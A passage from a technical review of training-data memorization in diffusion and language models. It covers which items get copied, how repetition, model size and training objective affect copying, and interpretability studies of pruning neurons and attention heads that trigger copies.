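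The most informative result is that models trained by two very different methods copied many of the same pictures. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 pictures, and 244 of those were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models reproduced. If the models had copied pictures at random, the overlap would have been about ten. Something about the shared pictures, or about their place in the collection, must therefore make them easier to copy.

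### Simple, prototypical and unusual pictures

Researchers have given three different answers to what such pictures have in common. Somepalli and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models copied simple pictures more. They measured complexity by the spread of an image's brightness values and by its file size after JPEG compression. For a model trained without duplicates, the correlation between complexity and the similarity of the output to its closest training picture was −0.32 on the first measure and −0.29 on the second. With about 4,000 generated images, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity.

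Part of the correlation may also come from SSCD falsely matching images that share only a simple texture, which would make simple pictures look more copied than they are.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, instead found that models first copy items made of common parts. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar expands one symbol into two, then expands each of those into two, for four rounds in total, which gives strings of 16 characters. At one chosen round, some expansion rules were used much more often than others. Every complete string in the training set was different, so duplication gave no string an advantage.

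The team saved the model at intervals, generated 100,000 strings each time and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings built with frequent rules appeared earlier on average, probably because their parts occur in many other strings, so the model trains on those parts far more often. Deduplication that compares whole items would not remove this effect.

The result also held for 10,000 face photographs from CelebA, which describes each face by 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". The team used these attributes to estimate how common each combination was, and the model copied faces with common combinations earlier in training. The estimate covers only the 40 attributes, so a photograph of a face with common attributes could still be unusual in its background or lighting.

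Most of the evidence about outliers comes from tests that start from the training picture. When Nasr and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by how easily a membership test detected them, the easiest all looked very different from the rest of the dataset. (The hardest were duplicates, partly because a model may have trained on an identical copy of a picture that was left out of its training set.) But a membership test detects only that a model has a lower loss on a picture, which can be true even if the model can't reproduce it.

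López Amado and colleagues ran an experiment that reconciles much of this evidence. They trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus a few pictures from other sources. Some of these were similar to CIFAR-10 and others very different, such as coloured handwritten digits. They put 1 to 32 copies of each added picture into only one model's training set, so that they could compare a model trained on the picture with an otherwise similar model that was not.

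They tested for memorization in two ways. They generated 100,000 images and counted copies. They also gave the denoiser a clean picture, set its noise level, and checked whether it returned the picture nearly unchanged. A model that hasn't memorized the picture pulls it towards a blur or a more familiar image. The picture's critical scale is the highest noise level at which the model still returns it nearly unchanged.

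For the exact denoiser, they proved how this scale depends on distance and duplication. Suppose a picture makes up a small fraction θ of the training set and everything else lies at a single point a distance d away. The critical scale is then approximately

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the scale, but extra copies have much less effect. For a picture that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the scale is about 0.23d, and eight copies raise it only to about 0.26d. An isolated picture can therefore be firmly memorized from a single copy. Trained networks do not follow the formula exactly, but distance also had a larger effect than duplication in those networks.

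In the first test, pictures with four copies or fewer almost never appeared among the generated images, whatever their source. They began to appear at about eight copies, and every added picture appeared by 16. But the second test detected 8 of the 12 coloured digits that had occurred only once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of digits the models had not seen. It needed about eight copies to detect pictures resembling the rest of CIFAR-10.

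So a model can store an outlier that it hardly ever generates. Starting from random noise, it is unlikely to produce a picture that makes up a tiny share of the data, however distinct that picture is. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when an item first appeared in the output, so their method would miss an outlier that was stored but not generated. Their experiment is good evidence about which items a model reproduces first, but weaker evidence about which it stores first.

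A caption could lead a model to reproduce such an outlier. That would fit the three unusual, unduplicated pictures that Imagen reproduced from their captions, whereas a CIFAR-10 model without captions can reproduce a particular picture only by chance. It would also explain why no single kind of picture is always most at risk. The experiment with digits does not show this directly because its models had no captions.

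The second test also has a weakness. The tester supplies the picture, so the test doesn't show whether someone without it could recover it. The comparison with a model that never trained on the picture does rule out the simplest objection, that any denoiser would return such a picture. Nasr and colleagues came closer to testing recovery without the picture by covering the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and having models fill it in 5,000 times. The best attempts were much closer to the original when the model had trained on the picture, so half a picture can be enough to retrieve information that ordinary generation would rarely reveal.

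### Between a copy and a pattern

A model can also reproduce a specific detail from its training data too often without copying any single item. Naseh and colleagues studied how the word "astronaut" leads Stable Diffusion to add a US flag. In a sample of training pictures with "astronaut" in the caption, about 10% showed the flag, though the captions did not mention it. When they asked the model for an astronaut in a Russian Orlan spacesuit, 97.8% of 500 images contained the flag. For a child astronaut riding a dog, it was 24%. The exact percentages are doubtful because the team had first fine-tuned the model on pictures from Midjourney, which may have contained flags as well.

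Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could measure partial copying more exactly, because the grammar told them every valid fragment a model might produce. Some valid fragments will match the training set by chance. If the training set contains a fraction f of all valid fragments and a fraction p of the model's fragments match it, the excess is

λ = (p − f) / (1 − f)

For instance, if 40% of valid fragments occur in the training set and 55% of the output matches it, λ is 0.25. The measure rose before the model copied any complete string, and it rose first for the most frequent rules. During this period the model also used those rules more often than they appear in the training data and neglected rarer ones. The team saw a similar phase with faces, in which the output became more typical before copying spread. They identify this blandness with AI "slop".

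Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe a still weaker trace they call structural memorization, in which a model treats its training pictures systematically differently from unseen ones, whether or not it ever outputs a copy. They added equal amounts of noise to training and unseen pictures and compared how well the model restored them. The gap grew with training time and network size and was widest at medium noise levels, where Dodson and colleagues had located the cause of copying.

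They then looked for the same bias in pictures the model was generating. At intermediate stages, they compared the model's current estimate of the finished picture with its 20 nearest neighbours among the training pictures and among unseen pictures of the same category. The estimates were closer to the training pictures, and this bias grew with longer training and larger networks. But the estimates also became more similar to the unseen pictures, so a model can produce more realistic pictures while also memorizing more.

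Finer labels also widened the gap between training and unseen pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann sorted CIFAR-10 into different numbers of groups by visual similarity and trained a model on each version. The gap grew with the number of groups, particularly at heavier noise, where the label has most influence. This agrees with the random-label experiments, although most of the effect here fell short of copying. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open whether a stronger bias of this kind makes a model more likely to output a copy.

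## Controlled training of text and code models: repetition, size and training objective

Language models learn in the same way as code models, but they are much better suited to experiments because several groups have released families of them together with their training data. The Pythia family, for instance, includes models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers can count how often a passage occurred in the data, find out when a model learned it, or resume training from a checkpoint with one passage added. Pythia's training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, includes some open-source programs.

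### Repetition, size and prompt length

Much of this research starts from three trends in GPT-Neo, an earlier model family trained on the Pile, that Carlini, Lee and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They took passages that occurred up to about 900 times in the data, gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens, and measured the share of passages for which greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly. Every tenfold increase in model size raised this share by about 19 percentage points. The share also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of copies doubled. It increased similarly with prompt length. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

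These percentages are high because the researchers chose to include many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, the same model completed only about 7% of passages, even with prompts of 950 tokens. To check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the repeated passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones.

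However, model size reliably predicts how much training data a model reproduces only within one family. The team also tested OPT, a family trained on data that overlapped with the Pile. Larger OPT models again reproduced more, but even the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data and left out parts of the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which change mattered.

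*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization in language models. But passages that occur hundreds of times on the web are often licences, lists or form letters, which are also easy to predict. To separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability, researchers have to choose the passages and the number of copies themselves.

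### Adding a passage to one of two identical models

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia checkpoints. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on the same data in the same order, except that one copy also received new passages at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date. They then prompted the models with pieces of each passage and measured the longest continuation that matched the original.

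The number of repetitions needed for memorization differed between models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized longer stretches after 20 occurrences than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. A single occurrence had little effect on any of them. After seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens, and fewer with larger batches. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

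Pythia reproduces some passages that are very rare in the Pile, but Huang and colleagues consider memorization from so few occurrences mostly an illusion. They examined passages that the largest model completed although the exact text occurred less than once in 5 million training examples. Just over half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others continued a number sequence, combined common phrases, or differed only in spacing or punctuation from text that occurred more often. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the prompt breaks off in a list of medical abbreviations, and the model spells out the next one and continues the list. That exact text occurs once in the training data, but a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it also produces it.

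Better models also memorized more, even at the same size. The team inserted the same passages after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of Pythia's training, and later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. A model that already predicts English well needs to store less about an English passage. A copy of the smallest model that had never trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copy had memorized. Shuffling a passage's tokens usually made it harder to memorize, which supports the same explanation.

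Knowledge of language can't be the whole reason, because later checkpoints were also better at memorizing the scrambled passages. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences with no statistical structure to learn, and larger models still memorized them in fewer steps. Models that had memorized one such dataset also memorized a second one faster. Training may therefore make models better at memorizing, separately from any improvement in predicting text.

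### Larger models and larger datasets

Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training data together, but the two have opposite effects on memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on both 100 and 500 billion tokens of English text. They added book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions to the training data, with between 0 and 256 copies of each. They assigned the number of copies at random, so passages with many copies were not inherently easier to predict than the rest. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

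With the data and number of copies fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more strongly than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task. Its memorization also became measurable after fewer copies. This agrees with the trend in GPT-Neo and with the estimate that storage capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

With model size fixed, more data reduced memorization. The 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same inserted texts, repeated the same number of times, but on nearly every task additional copies raised memorization less in the model trained on more data, 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that an item's frequency relative to the whole dataset determines the risk. The experiment shows that the number of copies alone is not enough to predict that risk. The extrapolation for duplicated faces relied on the same idea.

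Dilution works only if the number of copies stays the same while the dataset grows. That is realistic for a password that leaked once, but much less so for a popular open-source file, since a larger code dataset will probably contain more copies of it.

The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on it, but the model needed 16 copies to reproduce such passages word for word more often than unseen ones. For some kinds of test question, a single copy raised the model's accuracy. The finding that one occurrence has little effect therefore applies to exact reproduction of long passages, not to every effect of training on an item.

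In a further experiment, the team replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases. At high numbers of repetitions, the larger model was better at giving a person's details from the name alone when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. Varied wording evidently helped it connect the facts to the name instead of to one fixed string. This is compatible with the finding that varying the captions of a repeated picture made the picture harder to retrieve, because in the biographies the varied wording was part of the item itself.

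### Forgetting during training

Wei and colleagues also varied when the inserted texts appeared, by training 1-billion-parameter models that received all the copies within one part of training. When the copies came only in the first quarter, earlier checkpoints had memorized the texts but the finished model had not, so later training must have erased them or made them impossible to retrieve with these tests. A model that received the copies only in the last quarter memorized more than one that received the same copies throughout training.

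Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, investigated what causes this forgetting. They broke each change in a model's loss on a passage into contributions from separate parts of the training update, such as the passage itself, the other training text, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

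change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the parameters change. Alignment runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the update points in the direction that improves the prediction. When alignment is negative, the update increases the loss and the model forgets the passage.

They compared two kinds of passages that the finished Pythia model reproduces: "recited" passages, which occur more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" ones, which occur five times or fewer. Passages' alignment with their own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. So training on a memorized passage had improved the model's prediction of that passage more directly than training on other passages had improved theirs.

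Training on other text affected the two kinds of passage differently. For recited passages, updates from other text were negatively aligned through most of training, so the model kept losing what it had learned and needed further copies to restore it. For recollected passages, the alignment was close to zero, and Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model stores these in a way that other training barely disturbs. Part of this difference may come from how they chose the passages. They selected from those the finished model could reproduce, which excluded any rare passage that other updates had overwritten.

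Memorization also began early. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages began to differ from the loss on comparable unmemorized passages after 256 steps. For recollected passages, this happened after about 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. By step 10,000 the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, at about the time its scores on a grammar test first levelled off. Small image models, by contrast, made good pictures long before they copied. This may be because their training data repeated every picture equally, while the Pile repeats some passages more than others, and a model can learn the most repeated ones early.

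Other text and weight decay caused less forgetting in larger models, which is another reason they retain more at the end of training. Researchers disagree about whether larger models also memorize sooner. Earlier work on text and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that they do, but Eichin and colleagues did not find this in Pythia. Their analysis used only 32 passages of each kind per model and approximated the training updates, because Pythia's developers had not saved everything needed to calculate them exactly. The analysis also left out code because much of it was boilerplate.

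### Near-duplicates and edited code

The experiments so far mostly counted exact copies, but programmers who reuse code usually edit it. They rename a variable, add a log message or reorder some lines, and a public project may have hundreds of such forks. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-duplicates contribute to memorization in ordinary text.

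They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and continued training four language models on data that included each passage and several altered versions of it. They used a membership test to measure how well the model had memorized the original, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. Dividing that number by the number of altered versions gives the effect of one near-duplicate relative to an exact copy. The table shows their results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

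| Change to the 100-token passage | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

The results for replaced tokens were similar in the other three models. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens at random spoiled the sense but still left a value of 0.43, higher than that of any paraphrase. Paraphrases contributed more when they kept more of the original wording. In a separate test, where the models had to write out the passages approximately, near-duplicates also increased the risk of extraction.

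Near-duplicates are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues took passages that occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large public text collection, and found about 4,000 further versions of each within 14 edits of the original. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ only in the name and a few facts, much like the catalogue photographs in which only the carpet changes. SlimPajama's developers had already removed near-identical documents, but doing so doesn't remove a passage repeated across documents that are otherwise different.

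If the figure for 10% replacement also held for code, 100 forks that each changed a tenth of a function's tokens would have roughly the effect of 65 exact copies, though a count of exact matches might find only one. Nobody has tested this on programs, and edits to code are not random. Renaming a variable changes the same token everywhere, and forks often keep their most distinctive lines intact. The replacement result fits the link that Meeus and colleagues found between near-verbatim copying and near-duplicates in wording, although shared meaning may still matter when a model copies only what a function does.

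### Fill-in-the-middle training

A programmer often works in the middle of a file, so a code assistant has to consider the code after the cursor as well as the code before it. Developers of code models such as InCoder and StarCoder therefore use fill-in-the-middle training. They cut a document at two random points, move the middle part to the end, and add markers to show where each part belongs. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it reaches the middle part, it has already received the text on both sides.

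von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested how this affects copying. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens of web text and old books, one in the ordinary order and the other with fill-in-the-middle. The book excerpts occurred between 1 and 128 times. The two models performed almost equally well on standard tests, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a difference in copying.

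The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced more of the excerpts that occurred 128 times. Its extraction rate rose steadily with the number of copies, while the ordinary model's began to level off. With longer continuations, the ordinary model still reproduced more passages, and the fill-in-the-middle model needed more repetitions to overtake it.

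von Arx and Dieudonné explain this by what each repetition teaches. In ordinary training, every copy of an excerpt gives the model exactly the same prediction task, which strengthens one long continuation. In fill-in-the-middle training, the random cuts create a different task each time, so the model learns many shorter pieces. For code, this would mean fewer long copies of files with few duplicates, but little protection for short, heavily duplicated functions.

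They also prompted the fill-in-the-middle model in its own format, splitting the 100 tokens of context between the text before and after the gap. Memorized text was much easier to retrieve from the text before it than from the text after it. With only the preceding text, the model's predictions for each token were on average as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens, compared with 60 with only the following text. Replacing the preceding text with an unrelated passage nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the following text reduced it less. Both models also reproduced far more from the beginning of an excerpt than from random points within it, which may be another reason Copilot's recitations clustered near the start of files.

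The experiment used prose, and every book excerpt in the fill-in-the-middle model's training data was rearranged. A code model that also trains on some copies in their normal order might combine the two patterns.

Other training objectives may reduce copying more, although the comparisons are less well controlled. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models trained to restore words deleted from a text. A 3-billion-parameter version perfectly restored 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%. But T5 had trained on different data, and filling scattered gaps is a different test from writing 50 consecutive tokens. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to compare ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several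 rounds. The diffusion models revealed considerably less memorized personal information. The team also proved that, under its assumptions, filling in fewer tokens per round raises the chance of an exact copy, with one token at a time as the limiting case. The model's operator chooses this setting after training.

### Other text in the prompt

Most of these tests give the model only a passage's opening. A real assistant usually also receives instructions, documents from a search or other files from the project. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested whether such material changes what a model reproduces. They tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 random passages from the web pages in the Pile. They measured the probability each model gave to the passage's next 32 tokens after the opening alone, and again with a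 related or an unrelated document placed before the opening.

Placing a document before the opening usually reduced the total number of extractable passages, although some passages became extractable only with the document. Most changes were among borderline cases, and the passages with the highest probabilities remained extractable in all three conditions. The added document made much less difference when openings were 128 tokens long instead of 32.

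This test counted a passage even if the model would produce the continuation only about once in 9 million attempts, so many of the borderline cases would never matter to an ordinary user. The count also includes text that a model could predict without having memorized it. The stability of the strongest cases is more relevant to code assistants. If programs behave like web text, adding other project files to a prompt will not stop an assistant from completing a strongly memorized function once the programmer has typed enough of it.

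## Studies of network internals: where a copied item is held

Training experiments change what goes into a model and measure what comes out, so they don't show where in the network a copied item is held. If it is held in a few identifiable parts that do little else, a developer could delete one photograph without affecting other pictures. But it could instead be spread across weights (the parameters that multiply the numbers passing through a network) that the model also needs for everything else it draws. Researchers have found small parts of Stable Diffusion that can be used to stop the model from reproducing a given image, but the evidence that those parts hold the image itself is much weaker.

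### How a caption steers the picture

Most of this research focuses on the cross-attention layers, the only places where the caption enters Stable Diffusion's image network. The text encoder first turns the caption into 77 embeddings, each a list of numbers for one token. The image network describes the unfinished picture as a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers.

A cross-attention layer has three learned matrices. One turns the numbers at each position into a query, q. The other two turn each token's embedding into a key, k, and a value, v. The layer compares a position's query with every key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

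wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The position then receives the weighted average w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₇v₇₇. If "hat" has a weight of 0.9 at some position, that position receives mostly the value for "hat". So the keys control which tokens affect which part of the picture, and the values control what those tokens contribute. Each layer does several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel with different matrices.

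### Neurons that switch off one copy

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the value lists for neurons involved in copying particular training items. A neuron here is one number in the list, and setting it to zero for every token removes its contribution.

The NeMo method uses a quick test to tell whether copying has stopped. Like Webster's search, it takes a single denoising step from several random starts and measures how similar the resulting changes are. It counts the copying as stopped when the similarity falls to a level typical of ordinary captions.

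The search has two stages. NeMo first compares each neuron's activity on the memorized caption with its activity on ordinary captions. It switches off neurons that are more than five standard deviations from normal, then lowers this threshold until the copying stops. This also switches off many neurons unrelated to the copying. In the second stage, NeMo switches neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and leaves off only those that would bring the copying back.

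On Webster's 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, switching off a median of four neurons stopped an exact copy, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. The median SSCD similarity to the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09, while the new pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80, so the choice of neurons matters. Switching off even 750 neurons hardly harmed ordinary pictures. Template copies were spread over more neurons, with a median of 21, and about a third of them involved 50 or more.

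One of these neurons is far too small to hold a photograph. Each has 768 weights, which take up about 3 kilobytes at 32 bits each, while a decent JPEG of a 512-by-512-pixel photograph usually takes tens of kilobytes. Some of the neurons were also involved in copying several pictures. Two of them, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the exact copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copy and that other parts of the network then produce it.

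### Weights and heads that many copies share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked instead at the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the picture separately. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals it receives. They selected the weights that scored in the top 1% of their row and higher with memorized captions than with an empty one.

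The team used ten random sets of ten memorized captions and found largely the same weights with each set, about 1% of the total in these layers. Setting the weights found with any one set to zero also reduced copying for the other 490 captions. The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. A search recovered eight of those pictures before pruning (removing the selected weights) and none afterwards.

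Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorization occupies a compact region of the network. But if ten captions are enough to find weights involved in copying hundreds of other pictures, those weights probably don't hold the details of any one picture. They look more like a shared mechanism for copying many pictures. The comparison with an empty caption is also weak, because a weight that responds strongly to any caption would pass it. Some of the overlap between the ten sets may therefore have nothing to do with memorization. Sets of ordinary captions would have been a better control.

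Lian and colleagues make a similar claim about attention heads. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion runs its network twice, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The researchers measured how much each head's attention weights differed between the two runs. With memorized captions, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers differed far more than the rest. With ordinary captions, the differences were more even across heads.

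Weakening the three most affected heads in each of those four layers reduced copying substantially. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three least affected had almost none. This is good evidence that the most affected heads contribute to copying, but "a few heads" understates their share, because three of the eight heads in each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were weakened.

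The team also removed the caption's specific contribution from the selected heads in different groups of layers. Doing this in the first four layers cut the average SSCD similarity from 0.51 to 0.16, and doing it only in the other twelve cut it to 0.22. The two cases differed mainly in how well the picture still matched its caption. That score fell from 0.30 to 0.26 in the first case and to 0.19 in the second. Copying can therefore be interrupted in either group of layers, but doing so in the early ones harms the caption match less.

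### Removing heads from text models

The most extensive removal of heads was in language models. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for heads they could remove from GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They did not consider memorization when choosing the heads. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads slightly improved the model's predictions, lowering its perplexity (the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty) from 10.1 to 9.2.

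The full model could continue 5,540 training passages exactly for 32 tokens, and the pruned model could continue only 473 of them, a drop of 91.5%. Removing 729 heads at random left only 330 passages, but perplexity rose to 147, and a model that can hardly predict text will fail to reproduce it. A search that used another benchmark to choose the heads removed 558 and left 1,133 passages. The two searches picked different sets of heads and both reduced copying, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. Their study is evidence against local storage, even though their method resembles the pruning of image models.

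The model could also have kept most of what it held despite the 91.5% drop, because a passage counts only if all 32 tokens are right. If the pruned model picked a wrong token 7.4% of the time, independently at each position, only 8.5% of the passages would survive (0.926³²), which matches the observed result. The model's token scores also suggest that it kept some of this information. Before pruning, the gap between its scores for the best and second-best tokens was 7.7 on memorized passages and 2.0 on others. After pruning, the gap was still more than twice as large on memorized passages (3.9 against 1.8). Some of the remaining difference may only mean that the memorized passages were easier to predict, because the researchers did not match the two groups for predictability.

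### Copies that return after pruning

The strongest evidence against local storage in image models comes from *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes the lead researchers behind NeMo. The team pruned Stable Diffusion with NeMo or with Chavhan and colleagues' method, then searched for other inputs that would still produce the copied pictures. They adjusted the embeddings directly instead of trying different captions, so the inputs they found may not match anything a user could type. They counted a picture as recovered if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.7.

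| Model and pictures | Recovered with the original caption | Recovered with the inputs the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, memorized, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Version 1.4, memorized, after Chavhan and colleagues' method | 0% | 72% |
| Version 2.0, memorized, after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Version 2.0, memorized, after Chavhan and colleagues' method | 0% | 53% |
| Version 1.4, not memorized, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

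The search uses the target picture as a guide, so the input it finds might supply the picture, and to some extent it does. For pictures the model had not memorized, the search raised average similarity from 0.17 to 0.48, and the team could make the model reproduce an arbitrary picture with more than ten times as much searching. The argument therefore depends on keeping the search short. At the length the team used, the search recovered nearly all the memorized pictures after pruning with NeMo and almost none of the others, which is hard to explain unless the pruned model still held most of what it needed to reproduce the memorized ones.

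Kowalczuk and colleagues then ran 100 searches for one memorized picture, each from a random starting point. All 100 succeeded, and the inputs they found were even more scattered than the starting points. These inputs also produced very different activity inside the network, about as different as the activity for captions of 100 different memorized pictures.

When the team applied the two pruning methods to these inputs, each method selected different weights depending on the input, even when the picture was the same. With Chavhan and colleagues' method, the weights selected for two inputs overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo seemed more consistent, but largely because it selected no neurons in three of the seven layers, which counts as perfect agreement under the measure used. Pruning 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% stopped the copies from returning but severely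 damaged the model's other pictures.

The team concludes that pruning conceals a memorized picture without removing it, and that memorization is not local. The table strongly supports the first conclusion, but the second goes further than the evidence. Many different inputs could lead to one place where the network holds the picture, and overall activity could vary widely even if a small, crucial part of it stayed the same. The team also compared activity only at the first denoising step, when there is hardly any picture yet. The results rule out a single point of entry, but the picture could still be concentrated in one part of the network further along. Nobody has found such a part, and Hintersdorf and colleagues could not stop the copying by switching off neurons in the convolutional layers, where one might expect fine visual detail to be.

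### The part of the caption that matters

Kim and No traced the trigger one stage further back, to the embeddings that the CLIP text encoder produces. They selected 458 captions that reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce one training picture. They then replaced some of the 77 embeddings with zeros and compared the new output with the original.

| Embeddings set to zero | SSCD similarity to the original output |
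|---|---|
| The end marker only | 0.95 |
| The caption's words | 0.42 |
| The padding after the end marker | 0.07 |
| The end marker and the padding, leaving the words | 0.04 |

The words' own embeddings contribute little to copying because CLIP's training compares a picture only with the end marker's embedding. The encoder processes text from left to right, so that embedding draws on every word before it. Changing a word in the caption can still prevent a copy, because it changes the end marker's embedding. All previously reported memorized captions were under 40 tokens long, so the repeated end markers in version 1.4's padding supplied more than 30 near-copies of that embedding.

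In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found that copied regions of a picture give unusually high attention weights to the end marker in the last denoising step, so these weights can be used to map the copied regions. Kim and No found that the padding next to the end marker also receives unusually high weights.

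The contrast in their table is somewhat exaggerated, because setting the padding to zero removes dozens of embeddings at once and often ruins the picture, which then won't resemble the original. Their other test, replacing the padding with a neutral token, is better because it caused almost no loss of image quality, and it still reduced the similarity to 0.14.

### The picture, the link or both

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, was trained separately and stayed fixed while the image network learned, so its summary of a caption cannot contain the photograph. The summary identifies the picture, and the image network has to supply its appearance. A model that reproduces a training picture when given its caption must therefore have learned both the picture and a link to it from the caption.

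A network can hold a picture without a link from any caption, since models trained on CIFAR-10 without captions still copy. NeMo cuts the route from one caption, but the picture remains available by other routes. In the caption experiments, varying the captions for a repeated picture reduced copying. This could have weakened the link from the caption, the network's memory of the picture, or both. The experiments can't separate these effects because they measured copying only from captions.

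This also helps to explain why removing a part can stop a copy without showing where the picture is. Consider a toy network whose output is

g(caption) × p

where p is a list of thousands of numbers that describe one photograph, and g is a single neuron that equals 1 for the right caption and 0 for every other. Setting g to zero stops the copy completely. A search for the smallest part whose removal stops the copy would find g and report that one neuron is responsible, although every number in p is still there. Any other input that activates the second stage would bring the photograph back. NeMo's results fit this picture well.

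The network might instead have no separate list p, and build the photograph from a particular combination of features that it also uses elsewhere, such as a face, a dark background and a certain kind of lighting. Removing the face feature would then stop the copy but also spoil other portraits. The damage from heavier pruning, and from random head removal in GPT-2-XL, is what we would expect if copies depend on such shared parts. It isn't proof, because pruning that much of any network would probably remove useful parts along with whatever holds the copies.

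To establish that part of a network stores a picture, researchers would need to show that the part holds the picture's details and is necessary for producing the copy. One test would be to transfer the suspected weights into a similar model that never trained on the picture and see whether the copy appears. This would be difficult because separately trained networks rarely have the same internal organisation, but it might work between two checkpoints of one model, saved before and after it learned the picture.

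### What "stored" can mean when the output is a matter of chance

Even a complete map of a model's weights would leave some room to dispute whether a work is "stored" in them, because they contain no file that one can open. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights of language models as statistical relationships learned from the training data. For a memorized work, these relationships are strong enough that the model could generate the work in many circumstances. They accept that extracting a work is evidence that the weights encode it in some form. Whether that encoding is legally a copy is a separate question, which had never come up in copyright law for something that might or might not produce the work when asked.

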